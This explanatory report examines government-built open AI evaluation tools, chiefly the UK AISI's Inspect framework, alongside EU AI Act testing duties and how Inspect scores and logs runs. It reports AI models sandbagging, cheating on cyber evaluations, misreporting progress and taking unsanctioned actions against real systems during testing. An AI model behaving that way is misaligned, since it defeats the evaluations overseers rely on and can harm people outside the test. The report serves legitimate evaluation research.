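# Government-built open evaluation tools as an independent reference standard for AI testing

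## Why it matters who defines good AI evaluation

Government-built open evaluation tools are programs and sets of test problems that public bodies write for testing AI models and publish for anyone to use. The best-known program is Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government. These tools became legally relevant when the European Union began to require developers of the most advanced models to test them to the "state of the art". The developers produce much of that state of the art. If they also decide what counts as a good test, the requirement may demand less than it seems to, and a measure built by someone else could be useful.

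### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes it from risk assessment, since people often confuse the two. A risk assessment identifies possible harms and estimates their severity and likelihood, while an evaluation tests whether a given failure happens, how often, and under which conditions.

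Suppose that testers want to know whether a model can break into a computer. They set up a machine, cut off from the internet, that runs a website with a known flaw. In a file that only the administrator can open they hide a short string of characters, the "flag". The model receives a description of the exercise and a way to run commands. It scans the machine, finds a login page, tries an input that might trick the page into letting it through, fails, tries a variant, gets in and opens the file. When it hands in the string, a scoring rule compares that string with the right one. A match is a pass. If no match has come after, say, a hundred commands, the attempt ends as a failure. (Security professionals train on the same sort of puzzle, under the name "capture the flag".)

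A model's score here also depends on the software and methods used to test it. An *evaluation framework*, such as Inspect, is the software that runs the test, records what happened and scores the result. A *task suite* is a collection of test problems with their scoring rules, for example, forty such machines, each with a different flaw. A language model on its own only produces text. The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools and control loop that turn it into an agent able to act over many steps. It sends the model's text to the machine as commands, brings back the output and prompts the model for its next step. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show the full extent of its abilities. Testers might reword the instructions, supply better hacking tools, allow a thousand commands instead of a hundred, or train the model further on similar puzzles.

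Elicitation matters because a low score may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers failed to bring out an ability that a more patient criminal would. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The test itself can also be faulty. El Filali and Bedar describe a task whose instructions omit a file path that the scoring rule assumes, so the test measures guesswork. They also warn against trusting a single success, since an agent that succeeds once and then fails intermittently may be unacceptable whatever its average. They consider prompt format and execution settings part of what a test measures. Two competent teams can therefore test the same model on the same forty machines and get different scores without either making a mistake.

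Governments already rely on such numbers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone planning the defence of a hospital network would want that figure from someone with no model to sell. The tests also carry some risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 AISI and two leading developers each published accounts of agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. AISI recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

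### The duty to test to the state of the art

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes its heaviest duties on the providers (roughly, the developers) of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities and reach could cause large-scale harm. When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University described the rules in 2025, a model fell into this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

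In the official text from the Council of the EU, Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of these models to evaluate them in accordance with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". It also requires them to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model and its safeguards. *Article 55* has applied since 2 August 2025.

The article names no protocol or tool, and it assigns no one to draw up a list. El Filali and Bedar argue that the Act therefore makes evaluation a legal obligation without fixing its technical meaning, which leaves providers to define it while evaluators still disagree about method. They see the same restraint in the United States, where the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not prescribe how much testing is enough. Some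 restraint is sensible, since a statute that named a particular test in 2024 would have been out of date within a year or so.

The two parts of the phrase are also in tension. A protocol becomes standardised after many people have used it and agreed on its details, whereas state-of-the-art methods are so new that few people have worked with them. A provider could satisfy either part at the expense of the other.

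This clause gets so much attention because there is little else like it. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that none outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard made at the Commission's request. Providers who use neither must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code in a process involving many stakeholders. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025 and, together with the AI Board, has confirmed it as an adequate tool for showing compliance. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft,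 Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, which deals with Article 55. Meta has not signed.

### A standard that providers set for themselves

Two definitions in the glossary of the Code's safety and security chapter matter most here. A method is "best practice" if it is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as one of the best at the time for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The "state of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

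The first of these definitions invites a worry about circularity, which runs as follows:

1. The Act obliges providers to evaluate their models well, and leaves open what evaluating well consists in.
2. The Code fills part of the gap with best practice, which is whatever the providers of the most advanced models accept as the best methods.
3. Those providers hold the strongest models, including unreleased ones and versions without safeguards, and between them they employ the largest test teams. So they are the ones who develop most of the methods and find out which of them work.
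4. What providers accept as best will tend to be what they already do, or can do at a cost they are willing to bear.
5. Therefore a duty to follow best practice may ask providers only for what they already do.

Even scrupulous engineers acting in good faith, asked which methods are best, will name the ones they have tried, which are the ones their employer paid for. The standard can also fall, because the glossary ties best practice to what providers accept "at any given point in time". If all of them drop an expensive test in the same year, that test is no longer best practice.

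The argument is weaker against a single firm than against the group. A provider that tests less than its competitors cannot point to its own habits, because the definition refers to acceptance among providers, so the duty can push that provider to test more. CSET cited a 2025 report in which fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. CSET itself judged the chapter far more demanding than industry practice at the time. Providers can also accept that a method is best and still not use it. The evidence therefore supports step 4 only with the qualifier "tend to".

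The claim about test teams in step 3 also needs some care, because AISI reports more than 100 technical staff. The claim about models is safer, because developers decide what access outside testers get, including access to the strongest versions.

### What the reply leaves open

A good reply is that the argument relies on the wrong term. Article 55 refers to the state of the art, which under the Code is a higher standard than best practice. On this reading, a provider that matches its competitors has met only the standard of best practice.

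The details of the Code partly bear this out. Many of its measures require something "appropriate", and the glossary allows best practice to count as appropriate if it is suitable and necessary for the purpose. The bar is higher for evaluations. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, and as a minimum they must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. Their evaluations must also be rigorous by a standard that does not depend on what providers accept. The results must be as accurate as the setting allows, give evidence about the model's behaviour outside the test, and be reproducible by other researchers. A university or a public institute can therefore advance the state of the art without any provider's permission, and in principle signatories must then meet the higher standard.

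It is still unsettled who decides what counts as the state of the art in testing. In the hacking example, a provider's new model might solve 30 per cent of forty exercises with a simple scaffold and a hundred commands per attempt. Its competitors test in much the same way, and the provider concludes that the risk is acceptable. A university group then publishes a better scaffold, which doubles the number of exercises that an older model can solve. The university group would say that the provider's test has fallen behind the state of the art. The provider could truthfully answer that nobody has shown that the new scaffold makes any difference to its latest model, since the university group has no access to that model. Both sides have a point, and an official who has to choose between them has no agreed standard to judge by.

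The Code's procedure does not fill this gap. A signatory that relies on a particular practice must record its justification and produce it if the regulator asks, so the provider makes the first judgement. The public sees little of the reasoning because, as CSET notes, providers need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only under limited conditions. CSET also notes that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk, although they must set it in advance. A provider may therefore end up choosing both the test and the risk level at which it has to stop.

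### Who else could supply a measure

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has to judge such disputes. A Commission decision of 24 January 2024 provided for it, and unlike the other organisations below, it has legal force. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the AI Office evaluate a model, either to check compliance when the provider's information falls short or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global annual turnover and have a model withdrawn or recalled.

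So far the AI Office has enforced the AI Act gently. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for when discussions are not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. For scientific help, the office has an advisory panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser whose work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But Christoph (2026), in *How Much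 Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says the unit in charge of systemic-risk models is small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators even smaller. With so few people, the office can hardly develop a science of evaluation from scratch and will have to adopt a standard that someone else has defined.

AISI is one candidate for defining good AI evaluation. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and runs it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests advanced models and says it has priority access to the top ones, but it has no legal power over the companies that make them. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in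 June 2025. CAISI is not a regulator either, and has tested companies' models through voluntary agreements. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacks the power to act on its findings.

METR and Apollo Research are two frequently cited evaluators outside government. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, started in 2022 as a team within the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. It studies how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, looks mainly for deceptive behaviour, such as a model hiding its aims from its testers. Neither has legal powers, but the Code creates a role for organisations like them. Signatories must normally bring in qualified evaluators who are independent of them, financially and otherwise, and give those evaluators adequate access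 and time. A provider is exempt if its model is no riskier than one already assessed, or if it searches early, finds nobody suitable and takes the extra uncertainty into account.

Outside the companies, the bodies that know most about testing therefore have no power to compel anyone, and the body with that power is short of testers. Open tools might let it use the other bodies' expertise. If AISI publishes its evaluation framework, the AI Office, a university and the provider can all run the same test in the same way, and the official in the hacking dispute would have a standard for checking both sides' claims. It is fairly hard to say whether, in practice, public institutes can supply a measure of AI models that is independent of the developers and good enough for others to check their own measurements against. The main case is Inspect and the task suites built on it.

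## What makes a tool a reference standard

In metrology, the science of measurement, a measurement standard is a reference that others check their own measurements against. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines it in entry 5.1 as something that embodies a defined quantity, has a stated value and a stated uncertainty, and serves as a reference. One of the examples is a buffer solution with a pH of 7.072 and an uncertainty of 0.006. If a chemist dips a pH meter into the solution and the meter shows 7.3, it needs correcting.

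JCGM's entry *5.6 reference measurement standard* defines a reference standard as the measurement standard that an organisation or the people at one site designate for calibrating their other standards. So someone has to choose it, and the choice may apply only within a single factory.

JCGM's entry *2.41 metrological traceability* describes a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations that connects a result to a reference, with each calibration adding some uncertainty. NIST maintains national reference standards for the United States and leaves other organisations to establish that their own results trace back to a reference. The same division of labour would suit Article 55, under which providers run the tests and the AI Office has to judge those tests.

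### Where AI testing fits and where it does not

A task suite resembles a measurement standard based on a physical object. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder in a vault near Paris, and JCGM lists adopting a physical object as one way to create a measurement standard. Testers do something similar when they agree to define hacking ability, for their purposes, as whatever a particular set of forty machines tests. But a published task suite gets easier once models have trained on the solutions, whereas looking at the cylinder did not change its mass.

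The vocabulary's term "reference measurement procedure" fits better. JCGM defines it as a procedure that people accept as good enough for judging whether other procedures give true results. In AI testing, the procedure would consist of exact tasks, prompts, tools, limits and scoring rules.

Suppose AISI published such a procedure and reported that, under it, a certain open-weight model solves 60 per cent of the forty exercises. A provider could run the same model through its own test setup. If the model solved only 25 per cent there, the setup would be missing abilities that the public procedure brings out, and the provider would have reason to distrust the score it had given its own new model. The open model serves as the buffer solution, since anyone can get a copy, but the copies must match. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of public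 institutes in nine countries and the EU, warns that different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

The comparison is weaker for the quantity being measured. Chemists can define pH without mentioning any particular meter, but nobody has a comparable definition of hacking ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates what testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, from a "construct" such as mathematical reasoning, which they can measure only through proxies. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post for CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that measuring a model's behaviour may have more in common with psychometrics, the field behind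 intelligence tests, than with physical metrology. That seems right, since an intelligence test can have careful norms and published error margins while psychologists still argue about what it measures.

A score is also uncertain, and only part of that uncertainty is easy to calculate. If a model solves 12 of the 40 exercises, and the exercises are a fair sample of a larger class, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 0.07, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 16 to 44 per cent. Repeated runs add more variation. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which the same set of science questions gave noisy results across ten runs, and NAAIMES notes that a model's answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. No formula covers the error from elicitation. A better scaffold can move a score far outside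 the calculated interval, and testers cannot know in advance how much better the next scaffold will be. Elicitation error usually makes a score understate ability, although leaked answers and cheating can push the score the other way.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current ways of measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. A workable definition for AI testing therefore has to be less demanding than JCGM's. A reference standard is a documented procedure that fixes the tasks, the elicitation and the scoring, reports results with whatever uncertainty its authors can estimate, and lets other testers check their own results against it. It is *independent* of developers if no developer whose models it measures controls any of those elements. A developer's own procedure could be an excellent reference standard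 without being independent.

### Popular tools, formal standards and legal thresholds

Wide use does not make a tool a reference standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a method's credibility should depend on evidence of what it can assess, under which conditions and with what limits, rather than only on its origin or how many people use it. The paper cites forensic science, where reviewers have gone back to examination methods already in use and asked what evidence supports them. The argument also applies to government tools, because a public origin does not make a test valid. Traceability does not make a test valid either, since, as JCGM notes, it does not guarantee an absence of mistakes. If the public procedure has a faulty scoring rule, every provider that matches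 it will have the same fault.

Formal technical standards are different from reference standards, although English uses "standard" for both. JCGM points out that French has *norme* for a written specification and *étalon* for a measurement standard. The harmonised standard that Article 55 anticipates would be a *norme*. NIST has outlined a text on AI testing that it proposes to draft for the international standards bodies. It does not expect the draft to prescribe particular methods, so such a document may be far from a usable test. It also expects to have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor. A *norme* could still require providers to check their results against an *étalon* that someone else maintains.

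A legal threshold is the point at which a measurement has consequences. The AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A well-calibrated speed camera measures a driver's speed, but a legislature sets the speed limit and can change it without adjusting the camera.

### Five layers that can be public or private

An evaluation has at least five layers, and each can be public while the others are private. People often call an evaluation "open" or "independent" without distinguishing between these layers.

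| Layer | In the hacking example | What outsiders can do if it is public |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The program that starts the machines, passes on commands and keeps records | Run tests in the same way and look for bugs |
| Tasks | The forty machines and their scoring rules | See what the test covers, and also train models on it |
| Elicitation method | The scaffold, the prompts and the limit of a hundred commands | Try to reproduce the score or beat it |
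| Measured result | 12 of 40 solved, with a log of each attempt | Check the score and read what the model did |
| Judgement of acceptable risk | The decision that 30 per cent is low enough for release | Dispute the decision |

Scores on MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark, are easy to look up, but readers can rarely find out exactly how the testers got them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 5,079 published results on the benchmark from eight organisations, and 98 per cent of them omitted at least one setting that another tester would need to reproduce the score. For six models, scores from different sources differed by more than the project's threshold.

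Shared software closes only some of these gaps. Paskov and colleagues add portability to the qualities that the Code already calls for in evaluations. An evaluation is portable if different institutions can run it without rebuilding it. A public framework provides portability almost directly and makes results easier to reproduce. The accuracy of those results, and whether they hold outside the test, still depend mainly on the tasks and the elicitation.

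Some layers can also differ between testers. NAAIMES advises that scoring should always be the same, but that prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. A reference standard for dangerous abilities might therefore leave the prompts open but fix the rules for finding good ones, such as how much effort to spend and which tasks to set aside for tuning.

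Measurement alone can't determine where to set risk thresholds. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute was renamed in 2025, AISI judged the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and thought governments should have a significant role in defining risk thresholds. Paskov and colleagues report that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, had by then committed to setting such thresholds. A public test would leave the choice of thresholds with those companies.

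### The argument in six premises

The case that public tools can serve as an independent reference standard has six premises:

1. A public body can build evaluation software as good as the developers' own.
2. The tests come from sources independent of the developers.
3. Other testers adopt the tool.
4. Results hold across testers, so that competent teams who follow the same procedure get about the same score.
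5. The institute can go on working without the developers' permission or money.
6. Regulators and courts treat the tool as evidence of the state of the art.

If all six premises hold, "best practice" becomes much less circular, because providers' opinions of their own tests no longer decide whether those tests are good enough. How strong each premise must be depends on the kind of standard.

If a public procedure is the minimum standard, a provider whose tests elicit less from a model than the procedure does has tested too little. The procedure's tests must come from independent sources, or developers would again be setting their own minimum. Results must be consistent across testers, or a provider that falls short could blame the difference on chance. A regulator must also be willing to use the standard. The other conditions can be weaker. The software must be sound, but it need not match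 the best that a developer has in-house. Wide adoption helps because users find bugs, but the AI Office could designate a procedure that few others use. The institute needs money to repair the software and replace stale tasks, but it does not need access to unreleased models, since providers can run the procedure themselves and hand over the logs.

A standard for frontier models has to keep up with the best testing anyone can do on the newest ones. The public software must therefore match the developers' own, and the institute must be free to work without their permission. An institute cannot know whether its scaffold brings out a model's full abilities if the developer has withheld the model. In *Early lessons*, AISI asked for versions of models without safeguards, the ability to train them further, and regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. It also wanted the company's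 internal results "for calibration". NAAIMES similarly advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's reported scores, in case they are unknowingly testing a degraded copy. Using developers' results this way is sensible, but in metrological terms it makes the developer's number the reference to which the public institute adjusts its instrument.

Legal recognition is also harder at the frontier. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could slow progress in evaluation and might even do harm, and they propose a standing EU taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards current. An outdated minimum standard is merely too low, so it is less misleading than an outdated frontier standard, unless providers start treating it as all the law requires.

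### Four hard cases

**A developer writes a benchmark and runs it in public software.** Only the software is independent in this case. If the benchmark is public, outsiders can inspect every question, but the developer still chose the questions and may have left out those on which its models behave alarmingly, so the result does not count as an independent reference. The benchmark could become one if a public institute tested its validity, took over the scoring rules and gained the power to add and remove tasks. Kalkar and colleagues' point about origin favours the developer here, since a good test is still good if a company wrote it.

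When a developer uses Inspect with an undisclosed scaffold, no one outside can reproduce the score, even though the software is public and the tasks may be too. If the model scores 60 per cent under the public procedure and the developer reports 75, the secret scaffold is evidently better, and the higher score is more informative for safety purposes. If the developer reports 30 and nobody has run the public procedure, either the model or the scaffold may be weak. Running the public scaffold as well and reporting both scores would provide the missing reference without giving away a trade secret.

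A secret government test can be a reference standard only if outsiders can submit something, such as a model or a scaffold, and learn how it compares. Hardly anyone could handle the Paris cylinder that once defined the kilogram, but countries could send their own kilograms for comparison. Governments have good reasons to keep tests secret, because models can train on published answers and some tasks would help a weapon-maker. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen. The Canadian AI Safety Institute favours "selective disclosure", according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets. If a government shares neither its method nor the chance to compare, its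 test may still be accurate and useful to ministers, but no other tester can check anything against it.

**Outsiders write most of a government tool.** According to AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Inspect has had more than 240 contributors, and its creator is now a founder of a separate organisation, Meridian Labs. Who writes the tool matters less than who controls it. It remains independent of AI developers if someone other than an AI developer decides which changes to accept, understands the code well enough to reject a bad one, and could carry on if the main authors left. If the tool is open source, the original institute doesn't have to fill this role. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that Inspect's public release would outlast AISI, but adds that tools give only partial protection when no institution has the authority to act on the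 findings.

### Independence from developers and from the state

A public institute doesn't sell models, but its government may want to promote the country's AI industry. In a March update on its AI work, NIST (2026) said CAISI's areas of focus include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad and tracking strategic competition with China. A month earlier, NIST (2026) had announced that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network's discussions of evaluation. Much like a developer, CAISI therefore has a stake in the result when it compares an American model with a Chinese one, though this is not evidence that it biases its scores.

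In Britain, the state's influence shows more in the choice of what to test. Rost observes that ministers set up AISI without legislation, its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, and its scope excluded bias, discrimination and broader societal harms. *Early lessons* lists freedom from conflicts of interest in choosing risks as one advantage of outside evaluators. Their choice may well be free of commercial interest, but a minister's priorities can also narrow it.

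Closeness to government also has benefits. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* points out that state institutes have national security information that developers lack. People who know which steps in building a weapon are difficult can write a better test of whether a model helps with them. Unfortunately, governments are least likely to publish these tests, so outsiders have to take more of the results on trust.

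A state institute can also become too close to developers even if it takes no money from them. AISI describes outside evaluators both as a check on companies' claims and as a "constructive partner" that helps companies improve their safeguards. Yet *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of an expert workshop, includes the caveat that an organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them. The same concern applies to an institute that evaluates a safeguard it helped to improve.

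*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) asks that auditors be free from commercial or political influence, yet lists government entities among the possible auditors. Kalkar and colleagues accept that no institutional design can guarantee value-free evaluation. They want evaluators to state their value choices and keep a record connecting each finding to its evidence, and they leave the question of how to gauge political conflicts of interest to further research.

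How much this matters varies by layer. For public software and public tasks, independence from developers is nearly enough, because anyone who suspects a national bias can read the code and rerun the test. It is not enough for secret tasks, for choosing which risks to study, or for judging how much risk to accept. In those cases, agreement between institutes whose governments compete would be better evidence. If British and Chinese testers followed the same procedure and reached the same score, neither country's interests would be likely to explain it. This requires a common procedure, but CEPA warns that governments may develop competing standards, which would leave companies facing overlapping evaluation regimes.

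## How the Inspect framework works

The first premise of the case for public tools is that a public body can build evaluation software as good as the developers' own. Developers keep most of their in-house tools private, so outsiders cannot compare them with Inspect feature by feature. But outsiders can check whether Inspect does its job, which is to run a test the same way for everyone and leave a record good enough for a stranger to check the score.

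### Why AISI wrote its own software

By February 2024, AISI had begun testing advanced models before their release, according to its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*. In May 2024, when its technical team had just passed 30 researchers, it published Inspect, the platform it used for those tests. JJ Allaire led the work. He had previously worked on RStudio and Quarto, open-source programs for analysing data and writing up the results.

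In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) wrote that Inspect was meant to be shared technical infrastructure for researchers, safety organisations, governments and frontier model developers. He thought open code would build trust by letting independent researchers review the methods, and that outside contributors would improve the tests. When Inspect was still new, he also expected it to influence the standards and practices that others follow.

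Inspect uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the program as long as they keep the copyright notice. The licence makes Inspect easy for companies to adopt, but it does not require them to publish their changes. A company could change how its copy counts failures and still truthfully say that its test software is based on Inspect. A regulator who receives a score would need to know which version produced it and whether anyone had modified that version.

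### One run from start to finish

Inspect is a package for the programming language Python. The tester writes a short file describing the test and names the model only when starting the run, so the same file works for every model that Inspect can reach. The hacking test with forty machines might look like this, in code adapted from an example in AISI's *Inspect*, the framework's main documentation:

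```python
@task
def forty_machines():
    return Task(
        dataset=json_dataset("machines.json"),
        solver=react(
            prompt="Find the flag on this machine and submit it.",
            tools=[bash(), python()],
            attempts=1,
        ),
        sandbox="docker",
        turn_limit=100,
        token_limit="2m",
        scorer=includes(),
        epochs=Epochs(5, ["mean", "pass_at_5"]),
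    )
```

The **dataset** is a table with one row per exercise. Each row contains the prompt the model will receive and the target, which here is the flag. Inspect fixes the format of the table, but whoever writes the test decides everything that makes an exercise hard, easy or broken.

**Solver and tools.** The solver produces an answer. For a quiz, it can be a single call to the model. Here it is `react`, a simple built-in scaffold, with two tools that let the model run shell commands and Python code. Testers can replace all of it, even with a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, which lets a public institute use scaffolds that developers have already worked on extensively.

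**Sandbox.** The commands have to run where they can do no harm. The model runs elsewhere, often on its developer's servers, and AISI explains that Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. The tester decides how much isolation an exercise needs. The sketch uses Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers. AISI's *Sandboxes* also describes a "local" option, which gives the commands the same file system as the evaluation. AISI recommends it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

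The turn limit of 100 approximates the hundred commands of the original example, but a turn is one reply from the model, which can contain several commands. AISI's *Setting Limits* describes further limits on messages, time, cost and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When an agent reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever it has produced, nearly always as incorrect, so a tight limit can give a strong model a low score.

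Inspect lets testers choose how tokens count toward a limit. By default it counts everything the model reads and writes, and an agent typically rereads the conversation at every turn. A tester can instead count only the model's output, or count each input token as a tenth of a token. Two teams could therefore report the same limit of two million tokens but allow their agents very different amounts of work. The log of each run records which kind of token limit applied.

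**Scorer.** The `includes` scorer passes an answer if the flag appears anywhere in it. This works for a secret string, but a model could also pass by submitting every suspicious string it found. For open-ended questions, Inspect can use a language model to grade answers. Unless the tester names a different grader, the model under test grades its own answers, which is convenient for trying out a new test but poorly suited to a reference measurement.

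Inspect has two settings that let a model retry a task. The `attempts` setting limits how many answers the model can submit within one run. If it were set to three, a model that submitted a wrong string could continue with everything it had already learned about the machine. The `epochs` setting, which is five in this case, sets how many times the whole exercise is run from the beginning. A score based on five submissions per run therefore measures something different from a score based on five separate runs, although both could be described as "five attempts".

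### When the equipment fails

AISI's *Scoring Policy* distinguishes a model's mistakes from failures of the test itself. An answer that is wrong or ignores the requested format counts against the model. If the scoring code crashes or the grading model returns something unreadable, Inspect leaves that exercise out of the average. In AISI's example of four exercises, the model gets one right and one wrong, the scorer crashes on the third, and the fourth receives an unreadable grade. The reported accuracy is 50 per cent because only the first two count.

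Leaving crashed exercises out of the score seems fair, since a crash doesn't measure the model's ability, but it can inflate the result. Suppose a model solves 12 of the 40 hacking exercises and fails 18, and the machines crash on the other ten. Inspect would report 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent. If the crashes happen mostly on the hardest exercises, that score is too high. By default, the first such error stops the entire run, so the problem arises only when the tester has told Inspect to continue.

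Inspect reports how many exercises it scored and how many received no verdict, but these counts can miss an ungraded run when an exercise is repeated. If one run is correct and the grader could not read the other, the exercise's default average is 1.0 and the summary shows nothing missing. The log still shows the ungraded run.

### One log, two headlines

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each exercise on any single run. Its average score will be about 20 per cent. The chance that it fails an exercise five times in a row is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that it succeeds at least once is about 67 per cent. The tester can truthfully report either 20 per cent or 67 per cent.

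The sketch above produces 200 runs, five for each of forty machines. A typical result would be that the model never solves 13 of the machines, solves 16 of them once, nine of them twice and two of them three times. That makes 40 successes in all. AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists several built-in rules for combining repeated runs, and they turn these same results into very different headlines:

| Rule | Inspect's name for it | Result | Headline |
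|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | `mean` | 40 of 200 runs | 20% |
| Solved at least once | `pass_at_5` | 27 of 40 machines | 67.5% |
| Solved at least twice | `at_least_2` | 11 of 40 machines | 27.5% |
| Solved in more than half of the runs | `majority` | 2 of 40 machines | 5% |
| Solved every time | `pass_k_5` | 0 of 40 machines | 0% |

By default, Inspect averages the repeated runs of each exercise. AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains that Inspect combines these runs first and then averages across exercises. Under `pass_at_5`, each exercise therefore scores 0 or 1 before the final average, so 67 per cent can only be an average over many exercises.

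Testers can also run an exercise more often than the number of attempts they want to report. If *n* runs contain *c* successes, the chance that *k* runs picked at random include at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With three successes in eight runs, pass@1 is 37.5 per cent and pass@4 is about 93 per cent. NVIDIA, the chip company, uses the same formula in its own framework, NeMo Evaluator, so this part of the method is common ground.

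The right headline figure depends on what the reader needs it for. A criminal can usually try a hospital's network five times and needs to get in only once, so the hospital should look at the 67 per cent. A firm hiring out the model as a security tester cares more about the average, or even the last row of the table. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an update on AISI's own work, calls pass rates the main statistics the institute reports from its pre-release tests.

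The average also does not show how the successes are spread across machines. A model that solves the same eight machines every time, and never any of the other thirty-two, also averages 20 per cent. Its `pass_at_5` score is the same, because repeated attempts solve no additional machines. By retrying, an attacker could break into far more machines with the first model than with the second.

Suppose a developer announces a score of 67 per cent and publishes the log. AISI's *Log Files* describes what the log would contain. A status field shows whether the run finished normally, and the headline entry gives the rule behind the score, in this case `pass_at_5`. The scores of all 200 runs appear below it, so a reader can count the 40 successes and calculate the 20 per cent success rate. The log also lists the solver, the model's settings and the number of tokens used. A single command exports the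 configuration so that someone with the same task files and access to the same model can repeat the test.

Inspect can also calculate statistical error. For a pass-or-fail test with few exercises, AISI recommends the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the usual formula when a score is close to 0 or 100 per cent. With 12 successes in 40 exercises, the Wilson interval runs from about 18 to 45 per cent, slightly higher than the range the usual formula gives.

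The log helps readers detect a selectively reported headline result much more than it helps them detect fraud. AISI warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. Inspect's editing function keeps the old score along with the editor's name and reason, but a dishonest tester could change the file some other way. For several large providers, Inspect also stores an ID for each request to the model, so an auditor could ask the company that served the model whether the request happened. This is useful when a university tests a company's model, but a company that tests its own model controls both sets of records. Inspect saves logs on the tester's own computer by default, and the tester decides whether to publish them.

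### Reading what the agent did

Even an accurate log with a clear headline result can mislead if nobody reads the individual runs. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Assuring agent safety evaluations* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in safety, for example if one is more prone to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. Reading the runs can also reveal bugs in the test software.

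The transcripts have become too long for people to read in full. Inspect Scout, a companion program from Meridian Labs, searches them with "scanners". Some scanners extract recorded facts, such as how many tokens the agent used. Others use a language model to classify what the agent was doing. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the American institute CAISI, describes building similar AI-assisted tools, which found cheating in CAISI's own tests.

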